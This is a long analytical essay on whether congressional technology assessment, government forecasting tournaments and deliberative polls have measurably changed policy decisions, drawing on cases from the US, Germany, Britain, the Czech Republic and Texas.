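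Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, distinguished a perfect or near-perfect defence of American cities from a more modest one that might still have military value. Carter warned that the proposed weapons existed only on paper, so they could not be analysed in the engineering detail possible for a real system. But Carter thought some general judgments were safe, and concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to be "the basis of public expectation or national policy".

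The office issued this as a background paper. It cost $29,700, just below the $30,000 that the director could spend without the board's approval, and the board never formally reviewed it. Pressler released it on 24 April as proof that there was little or no hope for the new weapons. Gibbons read long passages from it to the senators at a hearing the next day. Commentators soon treated the paper as the office's official verdict, although Carter had written it under contract and the full assessment had barely begun.

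In June the Defense Department asked the office to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and false conclusions. Gibbons asked three outside experts to consider the criticisms, and all three advised against withdrawal. Warner objected that none of them was sympathetic to missile defence. Carter had also thanked one of them, the retired general Glenn Kent, for help with the paper, so the review was not fully independent. The department's critics of the paper had a stake too, since one group of them worked for the missile defence programme.

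Members of Congress and journalists used the paper, but it is hard to find a decision that it changed. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), which is sympathetic to the programme, cites a 1993 article by two of the programme's former directors, who estimated that $30 billion had been invested in it. The government never deployed the system, though the institute credits the research with preparing the way for today's missile defences. Graves and Kosar say that the technology of the 1980s could not have made the programme work. Carter therefore seems to have been right on the main point, but Congress kept paying for years. It may have spent less than it would have without the paper, but nobody can observe what it would have spent.

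The polygraph review and the missile paper both went against the administration, and each began with requests or interest from members of both parties. The polygraph review had a broad panel and a narrow question, and the people who used the test took part. The missile paper had one author and appeared without the board's approval. This difference supports Cash and colleagues' argument that people must see a process as fair before they will accept its findings. But missile defence was the president's own project, with billions of dollars at stake, so even a flawless process might not have protected the office.

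The Office of Technology Assessment's advisory panel for the full assessment included Carter as well as executives from AT&T's laboratories and a national weapons laboratory, but the dispute continued. Warner counted about four opponents of missile defence on the panel for every sympathiser, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms was still accusing the office of being obsessed with proving Reagan wrong.

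### Why neutrality did not save the office

In March 1984, before the missile paper came out, Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on the board, warned Gibbons that entering such a partisan dispute might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office. Congress closed the office in 1995, and the dispute was only one of the causes.

Republicans had won both chambers in the 1994 election with a promise to cut federal spending, starting with Congress's own. The office cost about $22 million a year and was the smallest of the agencies that served Congress. Closing it would save very little, but the new majority could say it had abolished an entire agency. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, said the office had "done a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work.

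Some Republicans disagreed. Henry Hyde supported a plan to cut the office's budget by about a third and move its work to the Congressional Research Service. The House adopted a version of this plan, but the Senate's appropriations committee objected that the merger would seriously harm the research service. The office closed on 29 September 1995, and about 140 people lost their jobs.

Graves and Kosar believe that the missile defence papers contributed to the office's closure. Cato Unbound puts more weight on the office's lack of committed supporters, and the two explanations are compatible. Neutrality had made the office mildly useful to almost everyone, so few members had a strong reason to defend it, while some conservatives had a long-standing reason to want it closed.

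Bimber adds that the Office of Technology Assessment had a less formal role in lawmaking than the other agencies serving Congress. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates the cost of bills that committees approve, so Congress would notice its absence within weeks. By contrast, no stage of lawmaking depended on a technology assessment.

A shift in power explains when the office lost its funding better than any change in the quality of its reports. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, and members have tried several times to restore the funding. An amendment in 2017 failed by 45 votes. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget included no money for the office.

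### Whether the reports came too late

Both critics and supporters complained that the office was slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after the decisions. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University blamed the office's thorough research and review, which could take 18 months or more. A Congress lasts two years, so a committee that requested an 18-month study in its second year would get the result after an election, when it might have a new chair and different plans.

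The office's defenders replied that committees didn't have to wait for the final report, because staff also gave briefings, testified at hearings, wrote memos and answered questions informally. Representative Rush Holt made a different defence in 2006, saying that the reports were so timely that many were still useful. But even those reports may have come too late for the votes they were written for.

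These two cases make a simple verdict difficult. The polygraph review took nine months and came out five years before the law it influenced. The office had the missile paper ready for a scheduled hearing by publishing it without the board's review, but this speed made the accusations of bias harder to answer. Waiting for the full assessment would have given the office a better defence, but it would have missed the hearing.

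Counting how many reports arrived before the relevant vote could test Walker's complaint that they came too late. The Congressional Research Service quotes both sides at length but gives no such count. The complaint is plausible, since so many of the office's supporters shared it, but nobody knows whether a tenth of the reports came too late or half of them.

### The German office

The German parliament's office opened in 1990, when many experts expected it to fail quickly. It has now outlasted the American one by more than a decade. Grunwald, its head, attributes this partly to a strict separation between the politicians, who choose the topics, and the scientists, who do the research.

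About every 18 months, the office invites parliamentary committees and party groups to propose topics. It usually receives 40 to 50 requests and has the resources for about 12 projects. The staff use the requests to draft a programme of work, which the research committee must approve by consensus. The consensus rule protects the minority's questions but also gives each party a veto. Even so, the office has reported on contentious subjects, including autonomous weapons, genome editing and nuclear fusion.

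An outside research institution runs the office under a five-year contract, which parliament awards by competition. The contract requires scientific independence, and the institution's managers can't give orders to the head of the office. When a report is finished, the committee formally accepts that it fulfils the commission, without endorsing its contents, and the political argument starts afterwards. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's assessment institute has held the contract since the beginning, sometimes with partners. Because it has to compete for the contract every five years, it has a reason to keep all the political parties satisfied, much as Bimber's theory would predict.

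The office has produced more than 200 reports. Grunwald says most of them influence parliament indirectly, by helping parties form a position on a new technology, but gives three examples of more direct effects.

After a study of nanotechnology, which uses materials engineered at a tiny scale, the research committee took up the subject. In 2003 parliament passed a resolution calling on the government to support research into whether such materials were toxic. This is a fairly convincing case of influence, because the resolution followed the study and the committee connected them. But Grunwald doesn't say how much research the government then funded, or whether it made products safer.

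A 2011 study predicted that a long power cut across several regions would cause numerous deaths after only a few days. According to Grunwald, this led to a critical review of civil protection and to measures that made the public and essential services safer. Officials could use the findings without first settling a political argument, because nobody disputed the goal of preventing such deaths. Whether the measures would save lives is uncertain until a long blackout happens or someone runs a realistic test.

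The third example is the weakest. The office studied the twice-yearly clock change, and Germany's Christian Democrats passed the study to their allies in the European Parliament. Grunwald says the study led the Parliament to abolish summer time in 2019, subject to agreement among the member states. The Parliament voted that year to end the clock changes in 2021, but the member states' governments did not agree, so the changes continued. The European Commission had already proposed abolition in 2018, after a public consultation that attracted 4.6 million responses, so the vote had a more obvious cause than a German report. At most, the study influenced a vote that did not change the policy.

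### What other European offices can show

Most offices offer evidence that people use and like their work. In Britain, most parliamentarians in the 2009 survey had used the office's briefing notes repeatedly, and EPTA reports that about 220 members of the House of Commons and 170 members of the House of Lords had asked to receive every note. A House of Commons committee used a note on rare earth metals in its inquiry into critical minerals. This is good evidence that the notes reach people while they are working on a subject, which the American office's work did not always do.

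Satisfaction is weaker evidence when the people surveyed already support the office. The European Parliament's office surveyed the 15 members then on its governing panel, along with some staff, and found strong agreement that members needed impartial scientific information. The German office cites the number of topic requests as a sign of its value, but politicians can request a topic with almost no effort. The Austrian institute is more cautious, reporting that a direct link between a project and a political decision can sometimes be shown but usually cannot.

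A few offices claim to have influenced what governments did. In the Netherlands, the Rathenau Institute studied the growing trade in human body materials. A related documentary, "Baby for Sale", led the cabinet to adopt an official position, and the institute's researchers then advised the officials working on legislation. The study could plausibly have influenced the government this way, though the documentary may have mattered more than the study behind it.

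Richard Sclove, an American advocate of public participation, criticised the US office for not developing a way to include the informed views of laypeople. The Danish Board of Technology had included such views since 1987 through consensus conferences. For each one, about 15 citizens without special expertise spent two weekends learning about a technology and choosing questions. They then questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a joint report for parliament and the press.

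Such a panel is much smaller than the sample in a deliberative poll, so it can't show what the population would think. Its members also have to agree on a text, which may encourage them to compromise or leave out their sharpest disagreements. But they can raise questions the organisers had not thought of and explain their reasons.

The best-known claim of influence concerns the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The citizens opposed public funding for genetic engineering of animals, and parliament left such research out of its first biotechnology programme. This suggests that the panel influenced parliament, but many Danish politicians already had doubts about the technology, and the panel could have given them support for a choice they preferred. No one knows whether the decision protected the public or merely delayed useful research. Like the American office's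 neutrality, the board's popularity abroad didn't protect it. In 2012 it lost its status as a public body and continued as a private foundation.

### The present American unit

After 1995 Congress gradually returned to technology assessment through its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2001 it set aside up to $500,000 for a trial assessment. The GAO chose to study biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition, for border control, and consulted 35 outside experts. The report was due on 15 June 2002 and appeared that November. The GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, about one a year, while the Office of Technology Assessment had completed 15 to 20 reports a year in the 1980s.

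In 2019 the GAO created a larger unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) describes how the old office's rise and fall shaped the new unit, and argues that the unit's growth will depend on winning legislators' trust. Congress can't abolish the unit for a symbolic saving as easily as it abolished the separate office, because the unit is part of a much larger agency. But the unit shares that agency's political risks. In 2025 the House proposed cutting the GAO's total budget for the 2026 financial year by about half, to $415 million, though Congress eventually kept it at about $812 million.

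The GAO has advertised a return of $112 for every dollar that Congress spends on it. That figure covers the whole agency, including its audits of government programmes, so it doesn't show whether technology assessments save money. In 2018 Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study the scientific advice that lawmakers receive. The academy recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service, but it studied what Congress needed and did not measure whether earlier assessments had improved any laws.

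## Are government forecasting tournaments accurate, and were they used?

Forecasts are easier to check than technology assessments. Between 2010 and 2020, American intelligence agencies tested whether crowds of forecasters could improve on their analysts' reports. The crowds were fairly accurate, though less so than their admirers often claim, but the agencies hardly used their predictions. Britain and the Czech Republic have tried similar schemes, and the best evidence that officials used a forecast comes from the Czech scheme.

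### How the Good Judgment Project won

The research teams in IARPA's contest used prediction polls, in which people state a probability. This is easier than trading in a prediction market. In a market, a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon might sell for 60 cents, which implies a 60% chance. Samotin and colleagues attribute the Good Judgment Project's success to training, teamwork and giving extra weight to the best forecasters' predictions.

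The training taught people to resist common biases and to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. For example, to predict whether a president will lose power within six months, a forecaster would start with how often similar presidents lose power in any six-month period, then adjust for the latest news. The project also found that people forecast better in teams. Its algorithm identified the most accurate participants, the "superforecasters", and gave their predictions more weight.

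Suppose four people forecast whether a country will test a missile by June. Two with excellent records say 85% and 95%, and two with ordinary records say 40% and 60%.

- Simple average: (85 + 95 + 40 + 60) ÷ 4 = 70%
- Triple weight for the two best: (3 × 85 + 3 × 95 + 40 + 60) ÷ 8 = 80%
- After pushing the result away from 50%: about 94%

The project did something very similar to the last step, even though that step looks like cheating. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, the project turned an average of 80% into 95%, and an average of 30% into 15%. Squaring the odds has almost the same effect. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1 when squared, or 94%.

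Pushing the group's average forecast closer to 0% or 100% makes sense if the forecasters know different things. If two people start at even odds and each sees a separate piece of evidence that raises the odds to 4 to 1, each will say 80%. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both people had read the same newspaper article, 80% would be right, and the push would make the group overconfident.

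If the missile test happens, the three answers get Brier scores of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.004. If it doesn't, they get 0.49, 0.64 and 0.88. Moving from 80% to 94% therefore improves the average score only if events the crowd puts at 80% happen more than 87% of the time. Organisers can check this against past questions before they adopt the formula.

### The 30% claim

In the example, the choice of formula cut the error on a correct forecast by more than 95%, even though the four forecasters' individual forecasts stayed the same. That matters for the best-known claim about the tournament, that amateurs using Google and common sense beat intelligence analysts by 30%. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), which advised the agencies on setting up a new forecasting platform, repeated a version of this claim, saying that the Good Judgment Project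 had outperformed the government's classified prediction market by 25–30%.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin investigated the claim, which had reached the public through an unsourced leak to the *Washington Post*, in their review for the Institute for Progress. They found an unpublished study that reported a 35% gap, but the study had combined the two groups' forecasts differently. It weighted the amateurs by their past accuracy and applied several other helpful adjustments, while it weighted the analysts by how confident each felt at the time. In a fair comparison, the amateurs' lead was about 10% (a Brier score of 0.18 versus 0.20) and was not statistically significant.

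This correction is more believable because Yagudin helps run a forecasting group and had no obvious reason to play down forecasters' abilities. The correction doesn't show that the two groups were equally accurate, since a real 10% advantage can easily fail to reach significance in a small study. Leech and Yagudin still suspect that the best forecasters are at least 10% more accurate than experts with no training in probabilities. It would be impressive if forecasters even matched the analysts, who could read secret reports.

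If most of the 35% gap came from the formula, the agencies could have closed much of it without recruiting amateurs. They already had their analysts' forecasts and could have reweighted them by past accuracy.

Secret information also sometimes matters a lot. From early December 2021, American intelligence described the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine as "notable", and later as "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, didn't put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022, shortly before the invasion. This is only one event, but intelligence agencies exist to predict events like it.

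Governments can use both experts and forecasters. In a project with 217 questions about infectious diseases, experienced forecasters were only 3% more accurate than the average expert. Experts who also had forecasting experience were the most accurate.

### A market against written reports

The classified market opened in 2010 on the intelligence agencies' secure network. It used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. The Defense Department's research agency had announced a public market on political events in 2003 and dropped it a day later amid anger about people betting on national security.

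Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the classified market's forecasts with those in the agencies' ordinary reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports dated October 2012 to May 2014, each giving the consensus of leading experts from several agencies. Because the reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" instead of numbers, they asked five experienced analysts to estimate the probabilities implied, with one to four analysts reading for each question. They also posted the same questions on the market.

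On average, the market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points and the reports' by 42. (A 70% forecast of something that happens is off by 30 points.) The traders had newer information, because the questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But when the readers adjusted their estimates for recent events, the reports' average error fell only to 39 points. The market's lead was also smaller for older reports, although newer information should have made it larger.

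David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, argued in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) that the study had largely measured the readers' own opinions. Each reader had given a personal forecast just before estimating what the report implied, and the two numbers were strongly correlated. The readers' initial forecasts, made alone and without the report, were about as accurate as the market's, with an average Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188. After they read the reports, their score improved to 0.150, though chance could explain that lead over the market.

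Some of the correlation is to be expected, because any two sensible forecasts of the same events will be similar. A practical reply to Mandel is that a minister has to guess what "we cannot rule out" means, just as the readers did. On 22 of the 83 questions that two or more readers answered, their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. A report that one person takes to mean 20% and another 70% has failed to inform at least one of them, whatever its authors believed. The study is therefore good evidence against vague wording, but it doesn't show that using a market is better than asking one good analyst for a number.

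Neither the market nor the reports did especially well. Both greatly overestimated how often events would happen, and only 18 of the 99 did. The market gave 15 events a probability of about 70%, and four of them occurred. By a rough calculation from the published calibration figures, the market's Brier score across the 99 questions was about 0.14 and the reports' was about 0.22. Answering 18% to every question would have scored 0.15, almost the same as the market. Mandel's scores aren't comparable with these because they count a question once for each reader.

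Nobody knew the 18% figure in advance, but with practice, forecasters could have learned that most of the events these reports discuss don't happen by the deadline. The Good Judgment Project taught people to look for this kind of base rate.

In 37 cases, someone who read a report moved their own forecast away from its conclusion, and in 32 of these the new forecast was more accurate. For example, one reader began at 60%, took the report to imply 75%, and went down to 25%. The reports' explanations seem to have helped these readers even when the conclusions were wrong, which a market price without an explanation could not have done.

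### Why the agencies hardly used the forecasts

Over its lifetime, the classified market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course among analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put the project's forecasts into a report.

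Citations may understate the market's influence, since an analyst can consult a price without citing it. The same official thought the agencies' rules on documenting sources made the market awkward to cite. But no organisation wanted to run the market. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided a research agency shouldn't operate a finished system, and funding ended in 2020.

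Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence, from regional analysts to a national security adviser, and sorted their answers under five explanations. An answer could fall under more than one explanation.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Ignorance of the tools' accuracy | 48% |
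| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

"Bureaucratic politics" covered several complaints. No office was responsible for getting the forecasts used, and analysts gained nothing professionally by using them. The market also threatened people's status by giving a junior analyst's view the same standing as a senior analyst's. One interviewee could understand why middle managers would fear a system that recorded when they had been wrong.

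One interviewee explained the lack of interest by arguing that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Whether that difference matters depends on the decision. The regulator in the earlier example, whose cut-off was about 14%, would act the same way at 20% and 40%, but differently at 10% and 20%. Forecasters can't tell whether extra precision is worth having unless they know the probability at which the decision would change, and the tournaments weren't set up to find that out. The Federation of American Scientists complains that IARPA chose questions that were easy to write and score, at the expense of policy relevance.

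The percentages are only indirect evidence of why earlier forecasting projects failed, because Samotin and colleagues based them mainly on a question about how to get new projects past the research stage. For example, they treated the common recommendation to find a senior "champion" as a sign that decision-makers lacked interest. Many interviewees also had connections to the forecasting projects, which may have made them more willing than other officials to blame the agencies.

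The 48% figure is based on the assumption that the tools were more accurate and that officials didn't realise it. One analyst who ignored the market said he had thought its participants were bored and had no real job to do. Mandel's results suggest that he might not have missed much, at least if he was willing to write down his own probabilities, though his view of the participants sounds prejudiced. Better evidence of accuracy might have persuaded some of these officials, but the agencies never ran the simple trial that Mandel recommends, in which analysts and the market would answer the same questions.

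These interviews are evidence against the optimistic view's prediction that officials will rely more on advice when it is more accurate. Samotin and colleagues regard the Good Judgment Project as more accurate than the classified market, yet it had less effect on reports. However, if it was really only about 10% more accurate, officials had little reason to change how they worked, so the comparison isn't a strong test of the prediction. The complaints about status and blame are consistent with the view that interests determine decisions. The view that information has to suit the decision would explain the complaints about irrelevant questions, and Ciocca and colleagues add that some programmes had no clear user in mind.

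One proposed remedy was to make analysts mention any relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Among interviewees, 60% supported this. Opponents feared that analysts would treat it as a formality. The agencies could have tested the rule by applying it to a random half of their reports, then checking whether readers of those reports made different recommendations.

### Cosmic Bazaar

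Britain's government launched its own tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used it to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. They could use only public information. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, though only about 200 took part regularly each month.

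The British government kept the results of its forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, secret, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the forecasts were or whether any minister acted on them. The tournament did attract participants, which is an achievement in a busy civil service, and in 2022 Ciocca and colleagues described it as a success from which American agencies could learn.

The tournament's end date is also unclear. It was still running in February 2023 and had 2,000 forecasters by then. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for companies to supply an off-the-shelf platform for crowd forecasts on "high priority questions". The notice didn't mention Cosmic Bazaar, so officials may have wanted to replace it, revive it or start something separate. James Newport, the former Treasury adviser, writes in *why forecasting fails decision makers* that Britain has since closed its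 internal forecasting market. He gives no date or reason, and the government doesn't appear to have explained the closure publicly. The tournament may have failed, or it may have lost its budget for reasons unrelated to its value.

### The RAND platform

After the classified market closed, the National Intelligence Council backed INFER, a new platform open to the public. The University of Maryland ran it, building on an earlier project at Georgetown University. RAND took it over in February 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September.

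In *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), the RAND Forecasting Initiative reports that its participants made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. RAND researchers used some of the forecasts in studies of Russian disinformation in Germany, security in Africa and China's chip industry. The initiative also collected forecasts on possible trouble spots for an unnamed part of the US government. The overview describes what the forecasts "will help inform" but does not name a decision that they changed. The researchers did not make policy, so any influence their studies had on officials depended on someone reading them.

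In May 2025 RAND (2025) still hoped that the initiative would become the world's leading enterprise for crowd forecasting on policy. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President* (2026) listed it among a division's current work in March 2026. By August the initiative had ended, and its website was a read-only archive that gave no reason for the closure.

In its various forms, the platform had gathered 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people, close to the classified market's totals. The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative preserves the forecasters' rankings and the outcomes of 298 scored questions, but no record of how anyone in government used the forecasts. RAND still studies forecasting, and *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents it as an addition to analysts' existing methods, not a replacement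 for them. That might reassure analysts who fear for their status, but it doesn't make any office responsible for using the forecasts.

### The Czech ministries

Czech Priorities, a non-profit organisation, tried to avoid this problem by first asking officials what they needed to know. Working with Metaculus from 2022, it approached ministries one by one and wrote two to four questions on each topic. About 100 forecasters then discussed each set for three weeks. The organisers sent the ministry a report on the predictions and the reasoning behind them, and arranged a meeting about how to use it. The partners included 12 Czech public institutions and the Slovak finance ministry, and the topics ranged from the demand for teachers to the future of industry.

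The work was slow, and the organisers found fewer policy questions practical to forecast than they had expected. The most useful questions were often too specialised to attract forecasters. The number of weekly participants fell from about 160 to 40 over six months. AI forecasts might avoid this problem. Officials who chose topics that were generally useful or would support their arguments usually had too little reason to act on the answers. The organisers concluded that a forecast should inform work that a ministry is already doing.

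Their best example comes from the start of the Russian invasion of Ukraine, before the trial with the ministries was fully under way. Forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would come to the Czech Republic, and Czech Priorities turned their answers into two scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 people. Widely quoted estimates were in the tens of thousands. The actual number by the end of 2022 was more than 430,000. Czech Priorities and a research organisation built the scenarios into a study of how to integrate the refugees, which several ministries used to design housing, schooling and employment programmes.

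The forecast was accurate and arrived in time, and officials used the study that contained it. It's harder to know what difference the forecast made. The ministries could count refugees as they arrived, so they would soon have discovered that the low estimates were wrong. The study also contained much more than a forecast. Czech Priorities is reporting its own success and doesn't say which programme would have been smaller or later without the scenarios. Budget drafts from before and after the study, if they survive, would be the best place to look for its effect.

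### Documented changes to decisions

None of the published accounts of these programmes identifies an American or British decision that changed because of a tournament forecast. Much of the work was secret, so any officials who know of one might not be allowed to describe it. But one of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees advised advocates to collect a few stories of accurate predictions that had affected senior officials' decisions, which suggests that advocates still lacked such stories after ten years of the market.

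The refugee case comes closest, perhaps because the forecasters answered one urgent question for people who were already writing a plan. They needed a number, since planning for 40,000 people is different from planning for 400,000. By contrast, many of the questions in the American tournaments were about events that officials wanted to monitor but had no immediate decision to make about, so even a perfect forecast might not have changed what they did.

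### Questions about technology

Most of the forecasts were about politics and security, but several programmes also covered technology. From 2013 to 2015 IARPA funded Forecasting Science and Technology, which used a platform called SciCast at George Mason University to predict technical developments, partly to get early notice of new weapons and of technologies that terrorists might use. In February 2023 INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask their separate crowds the same questions on subjects including biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. The Czech trial's topics included the digitisation of society and research funding.

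In one of the RAND studies, researchers wanted to forecast how soon China could build its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and these restrictions will achieve less if China is about to build the machines anyway. A good forecast could therefore help officials decide whether the restrictions are worth keeping. The researchers planned to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND's analysts.

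But the date that matters for such a policy may be ten years away, and most tournament questions were about much nearer events. Most questions on the classified market were open for several months to a year. Organisers prefer questions that resolve soon because they need results to score people, find the best forecasters and keep everyone interested. Czech Priorities found that long-term questions were one reason participants stopped taking part.

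A common solution is to ask about an early sign of the distant event. Suppose the government thinks there is a 40% chance that China will mass-produce advanced lithography machines within ten years, and asks forecasters whether a Chinese company will demonstrate a prototype within one year. Suppose also that an early prototype has a 30% chance of appearing if China is going to succeed and a 15% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives the following results:

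- Prototype within a year: (0.4 × 0.30) ÷ (0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 57%
- No prototype: (0.4 × 0.70) ÷ (0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.85) = 35%

Even knowing for certain what would happen in the first year would therefore change the ten-year estimate only to 57% or 35%. A real forecaster, who might give a prototype a 25% chance, would barely change it. The result also depends heavily on the 30% and 15% figures, which are guesses about how technology develops. A one-year tournament can't score those guesses, so the forecasters' excellent records on short questions would be little evidence that the guesses were sound.

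Average scores can also hide the mistakes that matter most. If a forecaster gives a disastrous accident a 2% chance and it happens, the error adds less than 0.005 to their average Brier score over 200 questions. They could still finish near the top of the rankings, even though a government that relied on their forecasts might have been unprepared for the accident.

To test long-range forecasts directly, organisers would have to record them now and keep the records until the outcomes are known. The classified market lasted ten years and the Good Judgment Project's tournament about five, so both ended too soon to score a 15-year forecast, even one made on the first day.

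## Do informed citizens choose differently, and do governments follow them?

Governments can use forecasts to estimate how likely an accident or a power shortage is, but not how much risk or expense the public would accept to avoid it. Deliberative polls are supposed to measure that. The best-documented cases concern electricity in Texas, South Korea and Japan. Participants changed some of their views in all three places, though often less dramatically than later accounts suggest.

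### The Texas electricity polls

In the mid-1990s, electric companies in Texas had to submit regular plans for meeting future demand and take customers' preferences into account. Few customers had given power stations much thought. *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (University of Texas at Austin, 1998) reports that the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission, told companies to consult scientific samples of people who had first had a chance to learn about the subject. Eight companies held deliberative polls, the first in Corpus Christi in June 1996 and the last in Dallas in October 1998.

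*Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes how participants were recruited. The organisers telephoned random households, interviewed roughly 800 to 1,500 people for each poll and invited them to a meeting, usually at a weekend. They offered $150 to $200, plus food and lodging. On average, 43% of the people they tried to reach gave an interview and 18% of those interviewed came, so fewer than 8% of the people they tried to reach took part. Each poll had about 170 to 230 participants.

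Committees of consumer groups, environmentalists, shareholders, oil companies and large industrial customers prepared the briefing materials, and all the members of each committee agreed that the materials were fair. The meetings followed the usual format of a deliberative poll, and the share of factual questions that participants answered correctly rose by an average of 22 percentage points. In Corpus Christi, for example, the share who knew which agency regulated electricity prices rose from 25% to 75%. But learning was uneven, and in Shreveport the share who knew which type of customer used the most electricity fell from 53% to 40%.

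In the best-known result, the share willing to pay extra for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, averaged across the eight polls. The sums were small, with the median offer ranging across companies from $1 to $5 a month before the meetings and from $1.50 to $6.50 afterwards (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003, *Listening to Customers*). Lehr and colleagues also warn that people spend less in practice than they promise in surveys.

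Other answers moved in a less obvious direction. The first three polls asked nearly the same questions, which Luskin and colleagues combined into scales from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). The averages across those three polls were:

| Way of meeting demand | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Using electricity more efficiently | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Using renewable energy | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Building fossil fuel plants | 0.44 | 0.55 |
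| Importing power from elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Support for renewables fell slightly, while support for fossil fuel plants rose. Luskin and colleagues think many people arrived with unrealistic ideas about wind and solar power, then learned that large-scale use would be expensive and might be unreliable. Fewer participants made renewables their top priority, but more included them in the mix they wanted. In Houston, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that took part in the process, the share who wanted the local company to use more renewable energy rose from 51% to 76%. The two findings are compatible, since someone can want more wind power than the company has now without making it their top priority.

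The fall in support is better evidence of learning than the famous 84%, because a weekend that merely made people feel good about green energy would probably have raised support on every question about it.

The polls had no control group, but Luskin and colleagues doubt that outside events caused the changes, because there was little news about electricity at the time. They worried more that a few charismatic experts had swayed the participants. The eight polls gave similar results even though 141 of the 231 experts took part only once, which helps to rule this out. The polls could still have shared some other influence, such as participants wanting to look public-spirited after a company had paid for their hotel.

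### From the polls to the wind farms

After the polls, the companies began including renewable energy in their plans and spreading its cost across all customers. In 1999 the Texas legislature opened the retail electricity market to competition and required sellers to get about 3% of their supply from renewables by 2009. By 2003, companies had built more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity in the state, including 915.7 megawatts of wind power in 2001.

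Luskin and colleagues write that companies made large investments in wind "directly and consciously" because of the polls. Lehr and colleagues are more careful, and say it would be disingenuous to credit the polls alone. Both groups had a stake in the method, since the centre of Luskin's co-author Fishkin received fees from the method's trademark, and Lehr and colleagues had helped to run the polls.

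The 1999 mandate is the most obvious rival explanation, because most of the wind farms came after it. But the polls may also have had their effect through the mandate, if the results helped persuade legislators to pass it. Lehr and colleagues say that advocates had long claimed but couldn't prove that customers would pay for renewables, and that the polls gave them evidence. They add that the mandate caused little controversy, partly because bids for new renewable projects were already competitive with fossil fuel plants.

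Falling costs and the federal tax credit are more independent of the polls. Since 1992 the federal government had given wind farms a tax credit for each unit of electricity they produced. The credit was due to expire at the end of 2001, which helps to explain why companies built so much that year. But it was available in every state, and more than half of the wind capacity added nationwide in 2001 was in Texas, so something local must have mattered too. Texas has a lot of wind, and McGrath (2020), in *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas*, mentions cheaper equipment and the money ranchers could make from wind.

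The best evidence that the polls influenced a decision-maker concerns Pat Wood, chairman of the Public Utility Commission and a panellist at the first poll. In *The Great Texas Wind Rush*, Galbraith and Price describe how a participant asked for a law to encourage renewable energy and Wood replied that the market would meet any demand. The participant slammed a hand on the podium, the audience growled, and Wood said, "If that's how you feel we'll have to do something about it." This account relies on an organiser's memory fifteen years later, but Wood agrees that the poll influenced him, recalling that the switch in support "really opened my eyes".

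However, Wood's boss, Governor George W. Bush, had already told him to "get smart on wind", and by the spring of 1996 a trade newsletter was reporting that Bush wanted agency heads to pay attention to renewable energy. The poll resolved Wood's doubt that customers would pay more for cleaner power, but Bush already wanted the policy.

Deliberative polls were neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to require companies to buy wind power. Iowa and Minnesota did so before Texas, without any such polls. The Shreveport poll covered customers in Louisiana and Arkansas as well as Texas, but neither Louisiana nor Arkansas adopted a similar mandate. Both have much less wind than Texas, so the comparison is rough. The polls probably made the Texas policy easier to pass and may have led the state to adopt it sooner, but nobody can say by how much.

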